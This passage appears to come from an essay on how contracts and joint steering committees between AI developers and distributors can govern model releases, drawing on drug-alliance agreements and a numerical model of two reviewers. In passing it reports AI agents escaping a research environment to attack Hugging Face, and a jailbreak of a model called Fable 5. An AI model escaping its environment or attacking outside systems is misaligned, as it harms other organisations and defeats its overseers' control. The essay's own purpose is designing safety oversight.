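Changes after release can matter as much as the release itself. Fine-tuning is one example. Henderson and Lemley note that the more customers can modify a model, the easier its safeguards are to bypass. New tools can let a model act on a bad answer, for example by sending an email that it could previously only write. Launching in another country can introduce languages in which nobody has tested the filters. Requiring a full review of every change would halt routine work, so the contract can require full approval for powerful new tools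 and a short notice for minor changes, and let the committee ask for more.

The attack on Hugging Face exposes a gap in this list. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the agents ran on experimental models and got out of OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI had not released those models to anyone. A committee that reviews only deployments would have had no reason to review the test, so the contract should also cover internal tests in which a model could reach outside systems.

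A clear trigger also needs a deadline. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to put hidden marks in AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer add these marks, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Because this duty starts only when the developer learns of the change, a review contract with the same design would need a way for the developer to find out.

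The rule must also bind the right people. A company's product teams are part of the company, so its promise covers them even if they have never heard of the committee. Subsidiaries and subcontractors are usually separate legal entities that have not made that promise. The distributor should therefore accept responsibility for their conduct and require them to follow the same rule before they get access. Chambers recommends that licences for AI training content address affiliates, customers and subcontractors, and that logs support any right to audit. The same advice suits model licences, especially when there are two distributors between the developer and the end user.

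The committee usually cannot change any of these terms. AGG's *Stop, Collaborate and Listen (to Four Things About Collaboration Agreements)* compares the committees in drug alliances to small boards of directors that focus on the joint project. Their members tend to be scientists and managers whose employers have not authorised them to renegotiate licences or payments. If the committee could amend the contract, a partner with the final say when its members disagree could rewrite the deal alone.

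The contract can let an AI committee update a technical annex containing the tests and thresholds. The companies' authorised officers must sign any change to the committee's powers, the licence or the payments. The companies should also decide who determines whether a product counts as a "deployment", since a committee that can define the word freely can expand or shrink its own authority.

### An unapproved test under each rule

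A distributor might hold a working copy of an unreleased model for internal evaluation. Its travel app team could connect the model to the app and test it on 20,000 customers for two weeks without asking the committee, and the developer would not be able to see the traffic.

| Rule | Who notices | Who can stop it | How fast | Cost to the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Probably only its own staff | Its managers | When they choose | Embarrassment if the news gets out |
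| Duty to consult | Committee members, if they ask about missing plans | Its managers | When they choose, since a court order would probably come too late | Little or nothing in damages |
| Promise | The developer, if it can inspect records | Its managers or a judge | Days or weeks after discovery | The developer's small provable loss, or the agreed sum |
| Licence condition | The developer, if it can inspect records | Its managers or a judge | Days or weeks after discovery | The same, plus possible copyright or trade secret damages |
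| Technical gate | The product team, when the model does not load | The developer, by withholding the key | Before the first customer | A delayed test, plus a share of the cost of building the gate |

The licence condition makes little difference here. It gives the developer another legal claim, but doesn't help it see what is happening on the distributor's servers or get a ruling sooner. If the developer learns of the test in the third week, an injunction can only prevent another one. The agreed sum matters more, because the distributor owes it even if the test is over and nobody was hurt.

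Under every rule except the gate, an unapproved deployment can go unnoticed. The distributor's system could send the developer a daily count of outside accounts using each version of the model, which would reveal the travel app's test on the first day without exposing any customer's prompts. The count must be automatic because a team that forgets to ask for approval is likely to forget to report too. Even a company running its own experiment can miss what happens. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

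The gate works in this example only if the evaluation key fails on the app's servers. Otherwise the team can use the copy it already has, and the developer must again rely on the promise. A sensible contract therefore combines the gate with a promise, an agreed sum and automatic records. This costs more than a single clause. The expense is easy to justify for a model that can break into other companies' computers, but a distributor that resells a weak model may reasonably refuse to pay it.

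### When the developer ignores the committee

If the committee refuses to approve a model and the developer launches it in its own chatbot the next morning, the distributor will notice at once because the launch is public, but will find it much harder to stop.

Advice and a duty to consult give the distributor no more power than they gave the developer in the travel app example. A promise works somewhat better for the distributor, if the contract covers the developer's own products. If customers leave the distributor's service for the developer's new chatbot, the distributor can try to prove those lost sales, but it would be claiming for lost business when the committee's objection was about safety. A judge asked to stop the launch may also wonder whether the distributor wants to protect the public or slow a competitor.

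A licence condition cannot bind the developer, because the developer needs no licence to use its own model. The contract can instead provide that one of the distributor's duties, such as paying for or promoting the model, lapses if the developer launches without approval. This would hurt a small developer that depends on one distributor, but a developer with three large clouds competing to sell its models could absorb the loss.

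A technical gate also favours the developer, which already has the unlocked weights from training, while the distributor controls only its own servers. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic could not update Claude without approval from both the government and the cloud provider, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). A distributor with similar control can keep a rejected model off its platform but not out of the developer's chatbot. If the chatbot runs on the distributor's cloud, the two companies could agree that a launch needs a key from each of them, but a developer with computers elsewhere could move the model there.

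The most promising way to bind the developer is through its own governance. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, and the company's managers have to obey it. A partnership contract could require the developer to send every refusal by the joint body to a committee of this kind, and forbid a launch until that committee has reviewed the objection and approved the release in writing. The developer's managers could still overrule the partner, but only with the committee's approval.

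## How joint steering committees work in drug alliances

A company that agrees to follow a committee's decisions needs to know who sits on the committee and how they vote. Drug companies have written rules on both into many contracts. The agreement between Curis, a small biotechnology company, and its much larger partner Genentech is a good example. Law Insider's *Joint Staff Committee Sample Clauses* reproduces the agreement's committee clause alongside clauses from other industries.

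### The Curis–Genentech committee

Each company appoints the same number of its own employees, up to four, to the steering committee. The committee sets the research goals, manages the work under a written research plan, monitors the results and oversees the development and sale of most compounds. A separate committee handles one group of products. The steering committee also chooses patent specialists from each company, who report to it.

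Curis and Genentech's joint steering committee must meet at least every three months until the first application to test a lead product in people, after which it can set its own schedule. One person from each company is enough for a quorum. Each company's members share one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. If the two votes differ, Curis's chief executive and Genentech's senior vice president of research have 30 days to resolve the disagreement, and if they can't, Genentech decides.

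The contract makes exceptions to Genentech's power. Genentech needs the consent of Curis's committee members to approve the first research plan, amend the plan or the contract, settle a dispute in a way that conflicts with either, or decide anything about Curis's own products and patents. These exceptions protect Curis's property and the deal it signed. None of them concerns patient safety, which drug partners handle through other arrangements. If two AI companies copied only this clause, the one in Genentech's position would make the final decision on a dangerous launch.

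The quorum rule would also need to change. If nobody from Curis turns up, the committee cannot decide anything, and it is unclear whether an absence counts as the deadlock that starts the 30 days. A missed meeting probably does little harm to research that takes years, but if an AI launch needs the committee's approval, a distributor could delay a competing model by staying away. The contract could treat a missed meeting as a disagreement and send the matter to the executives at once.

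Some agreements allow more than 30 days. When Arcadia and a partner were developing plants and microorganisms that produce a genetically engineered oil, their committee had up to 90 days to resolve a disagreement. Two executives then had another 30 days before the companies could turn to outside dispute resolution. On that timetable, Anthropic would have released Fable 5.1 before a dispute about Fable 5 reached the executives.

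Large alliances often divide the work among several committees. *Successful Partnering in Drug Development*, a set of slides for practitioners, lists separate committees for development, manufacturing, patents, regulation and sales, sometimes under one steering committee. In looser partnerships, a committee may only exchange information. An AI review body could also divide its work, between a technical group that runs tests and a smaller senior group that decides on launches.

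Arcadia's committee had to keep minutes of every proposed action and every vote, and both companies could read them. The slides recommend getting the partner to sign off on the minutes and recording the reasons for important decisions. Minutes like these would show whether the Microsoft–OpenAI safety board rejected the two GPT-4 features it had not approved, or never reviewed them. But the slides also warn that staff emails can become evidence about a company's motives. This is sound legal advice, but an engineer who has heard it may raise a safety concern by telephone or keep quiet. A standard form for safety objections would help, because filling it in would be routine and nobody would have to decide whether to put a doubt in writing.

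### Counting the votes

Contracts outside the drug industry show the effect of the voting rule. Arcadia's committee could act only if all six members signed. QIWI, a Russian payments company, and the banking group Otkritie set up a committee with three members from each side, which could approve a proposal with four votes. The table applies each rule to an AI launch, assuming three members per company.

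| | One vote per company (Curis–Genentech) | All six members sign (Arcadia) | Four of six votes (QIWI–Otkritie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies favour the launch, but one member thinks it is unsafe | Probably approved | Blocked | Approved |
| One company opposes the launch, but one of its members disagrees with it | Probably blocked | Blocked | Approved |

The first column is uncertain because the Curis clause does not specify how a company's members decide their shared vote. They probably take instructions before the meeting.

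Arcadia's rule looks the safest because one worried engineer can stop a launch, but an employer that can replace its engineer can easily defeat the rule. QIWI and Otkritie could each replace their members at any time by giving notice. An AI contract that gives individual members a veto should therefore keep an objection in force until the committee has answered it, even if the member who raised it has left.

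The QIWI committee met monthly and included QIWI's chief executive, but it could only give advice. Its decisions were not binding until the governing bodies of both companies approved them.

Arcadia's agreement also let the committee delegate a decision to one company if all the members consented, and any four members could revoke the delegation. An AI committee could let the developer approve small updates on similar terms. It should probably let either company revoke that permission alone, because under Arcadia's rule a company that had lost confidence in its partner would still need one of the partner's members to agree.

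### Whom the members answer to

The members of these committees are employees of the partner companies, and the Curis contract requires this. The alliance creates no new company, so there is no joint business for them to owe loyalty to. Each member's employer sets their pay, decides whether to promote them and can send someone else to the next meeting.

Employees are useful committee members because they know the product, can get data from colleagues, and can see whether a decision is practical. *Successful Partnering in Drug Development* stresses that members also need enough authority to speak for their company. For an AI launch, though, the people with that authority are often the managers whose targets depend on launching. A safety researcher may judge the model better but be unable to commit the company. Each company could send both a manager and a safety researcher, but if the two shared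 a vote, the manager would usually prevail.

Divided loyalties do little harm when the companies' interests differ, because each side has a reason to look for faults in the other's proposals. OpenAI, for instance, advised Microsoft against the Indian test of GPT-4. The arrangement is much weaker when both companies want the same launch and other people bear the risk. Eight employees who all expect their companies to profit may quickly reach a unanimous decision, and none of them represents the users. Drug committees have the same weakness, but a regulator must approve the drug before it goes on sale.

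### How the process is supposed to keep partners honest

In *Contracting for Innovation* (2009), the law professors Gilson, Sabel and Scott tried to explain why companies trust such arrangements. Companies in fast-moving industries were depending on each other's specialised work even when nobody could specify the final product in advance. Economic theory predicted that they would instead merge or do the work in-house, because a partner could exploit the gaps in the contract.

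The professors answer that the contract commits the partners to a process through which each learns how capable and cooperative the other is. That knowledge takes time and money to acquire and is of little use with anyone else. The longer the partners work together, the more either would lose by starting again with another company, so both have a reason not to cheat.

One example is a 1999 agreement between Warner-Lambert, a large drug company, and Ligand, a small one, to find compounds that act through the body's oestrogen receptors. Ligand did the directed research and Warner-Lambert paid for most of it. A joint research committee of three people from each company, with a chair from Ligand, met every quarter and decided everything unanimously. The companies had to share relevant technology they already owned, disclose new discoveries promptly and report on compounds every month. Disagreements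 went to Ligand's chief executive and the president of Warner-Lambert's research division. If those two could not resolve one, either company could take legal action.

Gilson and his co-authors call this combination of shared information, unanimous decisions and named people to settle disputes a "contract referee". It addresses the risk that partners will misread each other's actions. Suppose Ligand's chemists object to a compound that Warner-Lambert likes. They may have found a flaw, or they may be saving their effort for another project, and Warner-Lambert cannot easily tell which. If it suspects the latter and holds back its own data, Ligand may retaliate, and the partnership can collapse even though neither company cheated. Executives who can see both sides' information may be able to clear up the misunderstanding before that happens.

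The unanimity rule also helps because it lets each company obstruct the other, so a company that chooses not to is giving some evidence of good faith.

Referring disputes to executives also works because staff dislike doing it. Gilson and colleagues point out that managers expect subordinates to solve problems, so committee members have good reason to settle their differences themselves. This helps when they disagree about which compound to test next, but it is a serious drawback for safety, because a member who has seen an ambiguous warning sign faces the same pressure to let it go. An AI contract should therefore make some referrals automatic. For example, a jailbreak that scores above an agreed severity should go to the executives whatever the members think, so that nobody is blamed for referring it.

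### Where the theory fits AI badly

The theory depends on partners being hard to replace. In another of the professors' examples, Apple sold a factory to a manufacturer called SCI and agreed to buy computers from it, while other suppliers made the same products. The professors concede that this weakens the informal discipline, since Apple already knew its alternatives. Apple would still lose something by dropping a supplier that contributed good ideas. Anthropic and its three cloud distributors are in a similar position, since each has other partners available.

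Dependence can also protect the partner that breaks the rules. Gilson and his co-authors accept that when leaving would hurt both sides too much, the relationship starts to resemble a game of chicken, in which each is tempted to bluff. Microsoft and OpenAI were probably close to this in 2022, when each would have found the other very hard to replace. The theory implies that this should have restrained Microsoft, but Microsoft ran the Indian test and OpenAI could not punish it. The theory is also about partners cheating each other, so it gives no reason to expect two partners who trust each other completely to be careful with the public.

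The Warner-Lambert committee's role also ended before anyone tested a compound in people. Drug research usually begins with three to six years of laboratory and animal studies. Trials in people follow, with fewer than 100 participants in the first phase and up to 5,000 in the third. The joint committee directed only the early research. It could recommend compounds for development, but Warner-Lambert alone decided which to take further.

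This makes the example much less reassuring for AI. The decision to give a compound to people is the nearest equivalent of the deployment decision that a joint review body exists to make. Warner-Lambert understandably wanted control because it would pay for the trials and knew how to deal with regulators. An AI company paying for a launch could make the same argument. Curis and Genentech kept their committee through development and sale, so a longer role is possible, but Genentech could usually decide disputes.

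### What researchers have measured

Reuer and Klijn (2018) observed in *Governance of Hybrid Organizations* that few people have studied steering committees systematically. Most research so far has been on when companies create them. In *Mechanisms of hybrid governance*, Reuer and Devarakonda (2016) analysed drug alliances in which neither partner bought shares in the other. They concluded that a committee is more likely when the partners will have to adjust their work to each other as circumstances change.

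Devarakonda's doctoral dissertation, *Administrative mechanisms in alliance governance*, found that companies are also more likely to set up a committee when the technology is uncertain and when a partner could take the technology for itself. Both conditions apply to AI developers and the rivals that distribute their models. On this evidence, joint committees should be common in AI, but only one has a substantial public record. Others may exist in unpublished contracts, or selling a model through a catalogue may take so little coordination that the companies have not seen the need for a committee.

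Devarakonda and Reuer (2018), in *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations*, found that steering committees help partners share knowledge within the scope of the alliance and also protect against a partner misusing it elsewhere. The protection matters most when the partner values the knowledge highly and has the skill to absorb it. A committee can prevent leaks without stopping partners from sharing if it gives them an approved channel and tracks what passes through it.

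There is less evidence on whether steering committees improve results. A paper by Marvin Hanisch, Bastian Rake and Fabrice Lumineau, listed in the Academy of Management's *Online Program* (2019), matched 572 research alliances with the clinical trials that followed. It reported that alliances with steering committees were more likely to progress and did so faster, though the benefit was smaller when rivals posed a threat. The programme lists the paper as withdrawn, so its findings deserve little weight.

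That study measured progress, so even a flawless version would leave the main question open. Rightly stopping a dangerous drug would have counted as a failure. The finding about rivals is more relevant. The proposed explanation is that committees become rigid under competitive threat and respond less well to change. If so, an AI committee may work worst when a competitor is about to launch and the pressure to skip a review is greatest.

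### What a filed contract can show

Most of this research relies on contracts that listed companies had to file, so it misses deals between two private companies. The filed contracts also have redactions, which can go well beyond prices. In the Warner-Lambert agreement, asterisks replace even the number of hours that count as a researcher's full-time year.

A contract also records only what the partners planned. Reuer and Klijn call it a "fossil record" of the partners' intentions. The filing would not show, for example, that a committee with equal votes approves whatever the larger company wants because the smaller one needs its next payment. Nor would it show that a committee with few formal powers is influential because everyone respects its chair.

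Small samples add to the difficulty. *The Devil is in the Details* (Furlotti, 2006) examined four biotechnology contracts closely and found considerable differences that a standard distinction between types of contract could not explain. Gilson and his co-authors also relied on a handful of agreements and said these framed their theory but did not prove it. Larger samples have a different weakness, which is that companies choose whether to have a committee. They often choose one because they expect a difficult project, so a simple comparison could make committees look harmful. But well-run companies may be more likely to create one, which would make committees look better than they are.

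For AI, the drug contracts are good evidence of what terms companies will accept. Large drug companies have agreed to equal representation, duties to disclose and fixed deadlines with much smaller partners, and their lawyers know how to draft the clauses. An AI distributor that called such terms unworkable would be hard to believe. This research has barely examined whether a committee makes the product safer, so the case that it does has to rest on reasoning about incentives and on what happens when AI companies try it.

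### Sharing test results with a competitor

A review committee cannot judge a model without test results, but those results are valuable to a competitor because they can reveal the model's abilities before it goes on sale. A detailed report on a jailbreak may also show how the developer's classifiers work. The distributor has secrets of its own, such as how its customers use the models and where its monitoring fails.

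Warner-Lambert and Ligand had to share existing technology only if it was relevant to their field and helpful for the research plan. An AI contract could similarly require the developer to disclose the model's dangerous abilities, safeguard failures and test methods, but let it keep its training methods confidential. The distributor would have to report misuse and failures in its own filters.

The contract should limit who receives the results as well as what they cover, because the same subject can matter for both safety and commercial value. Mythos 5's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, is the main reason to restrict it and also a large part of its commercial value. The distributor could name a few reviewers who do not work on its own models, and log every file they open.

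*When friends are near foes* examines the risk that a company's knowledge will also leak to rivals located near its partner, and suggests a steering committee to oversee the partnership. In AI, the rivals may share a distributor. Amazon sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so a reviewer at Amazon who had studied Claude's weaknesses could be discussing a GPT model with OpenAI the same day. Assigning separate reviewers to each developer would reduce the risk, but would also weaken safety somewhat, since a person who has seen one model fail is well placed to spot the same fault in another. A reasonable compromise would let reviewers reuse an attack technique on other models, but forbid them to say which model it came from or how well that model resisted it.

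The penalty for a leak needs similar care. Apple could end its contract with SCI immediately if SCI committed a material breach of confidentiality, because SCI would learn about Apple's future products. Anthropic could hardly make the same threat to a cloud company that brings in a large share of its revenue. Barring the people responsible from future reviews and charging an agreed sum for each leak would be more credible. The developer should not be allowed to respond to a leak by withholding the next set of results, because the committee would then have to decide on a launch without them.

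## Who decides when the committee is split

If each company has one vote, every disagreement is a tie. Many drug contracts, including the one between Curis and Genentech, break ties by sending the dispute to senior executives (escalation) and, if they can't agree, letting one company decide (the final say). The contracts differ on which company gets the final say, on which subjects, and with what limits.

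### Three drug contracts compared

NextCure and LCB, which agreed to develop drugs in which an antibody carries another compound, split the final say by subject under a rule reproduced in Law Insider's *JSC Decisions and Actions*. Xencor and Boehringer Ingelheim gave most of the final say to Xencor's chief executive, as Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts* shows. Alnylam gave its partner MedCo the final say on matters that the public filing redacts, but Law Insider's *Common use of Decision Making Clause in Contracts* shows the limits on MedCo's power.

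| | Final say after the executives fail | What the decider may not do |
|---|---|---|
| NextCure–LCB | NextCure on clinical trials, applications to start them and making the antibody; LCB on making the finished drug | Materially expand the budget, or choose the products and research targets |
| Xencor–Boehringer | Xencor on the product and how to make it, but not on Boehringer's plant or production slots | Impose expenses or duties on Boehringer that the contract does not contain |
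| Alnylam–MedCo | MedCo, on redacted matters | Add to Alnylam's duties or take away its rights, push its costs above a cap without repaying it, make it break the law or another contract, excuse MedCo from its own duties, or change the committee's remit |

Other contracts divide the final say by territory. Pyxis, another of LCB's partners, decides on development in its own territory, and LCB decides everywhere else. This arrangement suits drugs because each country has its own regulator, but it suits AI badly because a jailbreak that works in one territory also works in the others.

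Dividing the final say by subject is easier to apply to AI partnerships. The developer could have the final say on training, and the distributor on the design of its own app. But a launch involves both subjects, so the contract still has to specify who decides on it. NextCure and LCB, for example, agreed that NextCure alone would decide whether to begin human trials.

The ban on new costs would often work against safety, because most safeguards add to the other company's costs, while launching a risky model may not. Anthropic's monitoring rule for Fable 5, for example, meant extra storage and review work for Amazon. Under a clause like Xencor's, Anthropic could not have used its final say to impose that work. An AI contract could avoid the problem by setting aside a budget for safeguards that either company can draw on.

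Two of Alnylam's limits on a partner's final say are worth copying unchanged. The partner cannot use it to excuse itself from its obligations, so it could not rule that its own test needs no review. It also cannot narrow the committee's scope after losing an argument in committee.

Even with these limits, chief executives can settle an escalated safety dispute by making concessions elsewhere, because they deal with the whole relationship, including prices and computing capacity. Such trades are useful when the dispute is about who pays for a trial. But in a safety dispute, the distributor might withdraw a sound objection in return for a discount, and the users who bear the risk would get nothing. The executives should have to record what evidence or new safeguard changed their minds.

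Some contracts also rely on good faith. NextCure and LCB must each act in good faith when breaking a tie, and Xencor's chief executive must consider Boehringer's position before deciding. *Kindred spirits* (Hanisch, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,225 drug alliance contracts, found good-faith clauses more often between companies that described themselves similarly on their websites. Partners who think alike probably need the clause least, while a developer and a distributor with rival models need it more but may find it harder to agree on one.

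### Why companies give one partner the last word

*Beyond the Bermuda Triangle*, an article for alliance managers, quotes a speaker who accepts consensus for most decisions but warns that critical ones can stall "if somebody doesn't own the ability to say yes."

Drug companies seem to share that view. In *Hybrid administrative interfaces*, Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024) found that partners are more likely to give authority to a steering committee when they have to coordinate joint work. They are more likely to write a contract that returns disputed matters to one partner when a stalemate would be expensive.

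An AI launch meets both conditions, because the companies must coordinate safeguards and each week of delay can cost them a lot of money. If AI companies behave like drug companies, they will create a committee and give one partner the power to override it. The study explains what companies choose. That choice makes sense when they bear the consequences of a mistake themselves, but much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people.

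Bargaining power affects who gets control. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) examined 200 alliances that biotechnology companies signed between 1980 and 1995. Lerner and Merges counted how many of 25 control rights, such as managing clinical trials or owning patents, went to the company paying for the research. They were testing a theory that control goes wherever it adds most to the product's value, as long as the research company has enough money to insist on it.

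In one version of the analysis, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity at the research company was associated with about one fewer right for the paying company. The effect is clear but modest, since that analysis explained only about 5% of the variation between contracts. The other results fit the theory less well. Research companies gave up more rights when the technology was at an early stage, although that is when their own knowledge should matter most. Lerner and Merges questioned whether the partners were really designing their alliances to maximise joint value.

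Case studies of two drug alliances show how differently partners can divide control. In 1978 ALZA, which had little more than $1 million in the bank and was losing about $2 million a month, gave the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy almost total control. Repligen was in much better financial shape when it negotiated with Eli Lilly in 1992. It controlled most of the work on the lead drug and its manufacture, while Lilly controlled marketing, which it knew far better. Repligen accepted a lower royalty as part of the deal that let it keep manufacturing. Similarly, a distributor that wants a veto over launches might get one by accepting a smaller share of the revenue.

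Some evidence suggests that one-sided deals turn out badly. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, studied 200 biotechnology agreements. When small companies had trouble raising money from investors, they were more likely to give a large partner most of the control. Those agreements were significantly less successful, and the partners were more likely to renegotiate them if the markets recovered. The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances* adds that these agreements were less likely to produce a drug that American regulators approved.

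Loss of control may not have caused the failures among drug deals signed in bad years. Companies with excellent drugs could perhaps wait for a better market, leaving weaker projects to be signed in the bad years. The pattern in these deals still resembles OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which the two companies rewrote in April 2026, once OpenAI had Amazon as another partner. A developer that gives up the final say when it is short of money should expect to renegotiate that term later, so the contract might as well set a date for it.

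### Authority on paper and in practice

Ciba-Geigy had less control over ALZA in practice than its contract provided. It had a large majority on the joint board that approved research projects, and eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board of directors. But ALZA's researchers bypassed Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions. After frequent disputes, Ciba-Geigy agreed in 1981 to end the alliance and sell its shares back.

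*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who knows little about the options will usually accept a better-informed subordinate's recommendation if their interests are close enough. Giving the subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, but the manager loses some control.

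A distributor may have a veto but lack the information to use it well. Suppose its contract gives it a veto, but it receives a ten-page summary of the developer's tests the day before launch. It cannot tell whether the summary leaves out a serious failure, and it has no time to run its own tests, so it will probably approve. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and here the distributor is in the manager's position and the developer in the subordinate's. A developer could therefore weaken the veto without breaking the contract by sending results late or sending too many of them. The veto should come with access to the model and a minimum period for testing it, which should begin only when the access works.

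*Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018) tested how much the power to break ties is worth. In the experiments, a chair and two other members voted on options A, B and C, and the chair's vote decided the result if all three voted differently. The chair preferred A, then B, then C. The second member preferred C, then A, then B, and the third preferred B, then C, then A.

In theory, the tie-break hurts the person who holds it. The chair will vote for A. The third member likes A least, so has reason to join the second member in voting for C. C, the chair's last choice, then wins by two votes to one.

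Real chairs did much better than that, mainly because one of the other members sided with them, even though doing so went against that member's financial interest. This happened more often when the chair held the tie-break legitimately than when the researchers assigned it at random. Changing the role's label had no effect.

When a committee has only two companies with one vote each, the company with the final say decides every split. The theory becomes relevant when a second distributor joins, because the two distributors could then outvote a developer that thought its tie-break had secured control. The experimental result matters for smaller committees too. If people defer to a chair they regard as legitimate even when it costs them money, a junior safety researcher may well defer to a senior one, so members should record their votes before the chair speaks.

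### A model with two reviewers

Simple arithmetic can show when a tie-break makes sense. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations that require several approvals for a project with those that require only one. The same approach works for a developer and a distributor reviewing a model.

Suppose 10% of proposed releases are dangerous. Each company's reviewer approves 30% of the dangerous releases and 90% of the safe ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

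If one company decides alone, 30% of dangerous releases and 90% of safe ones get through. If both must approve, a dangerous release gets through only when both reviewers miss the danger, so the rates fall to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) for dangerous releases and 81% (0.9 × 0.9) for safe ones. If either company's approval is enough, a release is blocked only when both reject it, so 51% of dangerous releases and 99% of safe ones get through. The table applies these rates to 100 proposed releases.

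| Rule | Dangerous releases approved, out of 10 | Safe releases blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| One company decides | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Either approval is enough | 5.1 | 0.9 |

Moving from one decider to two required approvals stops 2.1 more dangerous releases and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 3.9 times (8.1 ÷ 2.1) as much harm as blocking a safe one. Moving from one decider to two, either of whom can approve a release, instead allows 2.1 more dangerous releases and 8.1 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile if that ratio is below about 3.9.

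When the reviewers are identical, a single decider is never strictly the best choice, whatever their error rates. At exactly 3.9 all three rules have the same expected loss, and on either side of that figure one of the other two is better. If each reviewer approves a certain type of release with probability q, both approve with probability q² and at least one approves with probability 2q − q². The average of those two is q, the single decider's approval rate, so the single decider's expected loss is always halfway between those of the other two rules and cannot be lower than both.

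The three rules give different results only when the reviewers split, which they do on 20.4 of the 100 releases. If the reviewers are equally good, letting one of them settle these cases is no better than tossing a coin. The contract should instead require either release or a hold every time the reviewers split, depending on how much harm comes from releasing a model wrongly compared with holding one wrongly.

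About one in five split cases is dangerous (4.2 out of 20.4), twice the rate among all proposed releases. Disagreement is therefore evidence that a release may be dangerous, and a contract that treats it as a procedural nuisance wastes that evidence.

These numbers are only for illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on how common dangerous releases are. If 1% of releases are dangerous instead of 10%, requiring both approvals is best only when a dangerous release is more than about 42 times as bad as a blocked safe one. A dangerous release is probably not that bad for a slightly better chatbot, but it could easily be thousands of times as bad for a model that can break into other companies' computers. In the original example, if a dangerous release is more than 81 times as bad as a blocked safe one, even two approvals are not enough, and the companies should hold the model until they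 have better tests.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the companies count. If a delay would cost a developer $50 million and it expects to pay only $100 million for an accident, the ratio of accident cost to delay cost is two, and the developer will prefer a rule that releases the model when the reviewers split. If the accident would cost everyone combined $5 billion, the ratio is 100. Two companies that count only their own costs can therefore choose the wrong rule for the public, even when they negotiate in good faith.

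### Better information, shared tests and delay

Giving one company the final say makes more sense if its reviewer is better. Suppose the developer's reviewer approves only 10% of dangerous releases and 95% of safe ones, while the distributor's is as before. If the developer decides alone, it lets through one dangerous release in every 100 proposals and blocks 4.5 safe ones. Requiring the distributor's approval too cuts the dangerous releases to 0.3 but blocks 13 safe ones. The developer should decide alone if a dangerous release is between 1.5 and about 12 times as bad as a blocked safe one. Above that, the distributor's approval should also be required, even though its review is weaker.

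This supports dividing the final say by expertise when the stakes are moderate. The developer could decide whether a small model update needs retesting, and the distributor could decide how its app should warn users. It doesn't support giving the developer the final say on a dangerous launch just because the developer knows the model better. The developer's reviewers may also be under more pressure to approve, and error rates from a low-pressure test would not reflect that.

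A second approval helps less when both reviewers look at the same evidence. Suppose they read the same test report and automatically reach the same verdict half the time, but judge independently the other half. Requiring both approvals then lets through about two dangerous releases in 100 proposals, compared with 0.9 if they always judged independently. The threshold is still 3.9, but the second approval does only half as much good, and it would do none if the reviewers always reached the same verdict.

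A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same dangers. If their verdicts automatically match on 80% of dangerous models but are independent on safe ones, the second reviewer catches few extra dangerous models and blocks just as many safe releases. The threshold then rises to about 19.

Sharing results helps because each reviewer makes fewer mistakes with more data. The companies can get most of the benefits of both shared data and independent judgment if the distributor runs some tests of its own and each side records a provisional verdict before seeing the other's. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model themselves, which probably achieved much more than rereading Anthropic's test report would have.

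The calculation so far treats a blocked release as lost for good, but a hold may only postpone it. Suppose abandoning a safe model would cost $100 million and holding it for two weeks would cost $5 million. If the extra two weeks reliably show whether the model is safe, requiring both approvals becomes worthwhile once a dangerous release would cost about $19 million, instead of $386 million. Two weeks of testing will rarely settle the question completely, so the true threshold is somewhere in between, but short, cheap holds still justify a much more cautious rule than permanent vetoes do.

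Delaying a decision can be dangerous. The classifier Anthropic trained to block the Fable 5 jailbreak made users safer. If both companies had to approve every change, a distributor worried about extra false alarms for programmers could have blocked the classifier and left the weakness open. Either company should be able to add a safeguard on its own, but both should have to approve removing one.

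Drug contracts have a similar provision for urgent decisions. One clause that Law Insider reproduces gives the committee 15 working days to agree, but lets the company with the final say decide sooner if waiting would seriously harm the development, manufacture or sale of the drug. An AI version should use harm to users as the test, since harm to sales could justify rushing almost any launch.

### Either side can hold, both must release

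For a model that could do serious damage, the arithmetic favours requiring both companies to agree before release. Disputes still go to the executives, who can approve the launch only together. Under this rule, Microsoft's test in India would clearly have been a breach, since OpenAI had advised against it.

Drug companies already accept some limits on acting without a partner's agreement. Law Insider's *Decision Making* quotes a Cullinan Oncology contract under which a committee that is not unanimous "shall take no action on the matter at issue". This only pauses the decision, because operational disputes go to the executives and then to whichever company controls the territory. Law Insider also reproduces a term that gives Bioprojet a veto over its partner Harmony. Harmony cannot run a clinical study of the drug without Bioprojet's vote, unless a regulator requires the study to keep the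 drug on the market.

The power to stop a project is common. In the alliances that Lerner and Merges studied, the company paying for the research could nearly always shelve a project. Only 6% of the alliances that gave it this right also gave it control of the alliance's top governing body. A right to stop a project is evidently much easier to obtain than control of the whole project, although these companies wanted that right in order to protect their money.

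The serious objection is that a distributor can use a hold to extract concessions. If each day of delay costs a developer $5 million and a hold can last 30 days, the distributor can demand almost $150 million in concessions for lifting it. It may also want the delay itself if it is about to launch a competing model. In 1991, managers at ImmuLogic, a small allergy-drug company, similarly worried that a large partner would drag out negotiations until the company ran short of money and then demand better terms, so ImmuLogic sold shares to the public before negotiating. A developer with plenty of cash and other distributors is also harder to pressure, but a small one may have neither.

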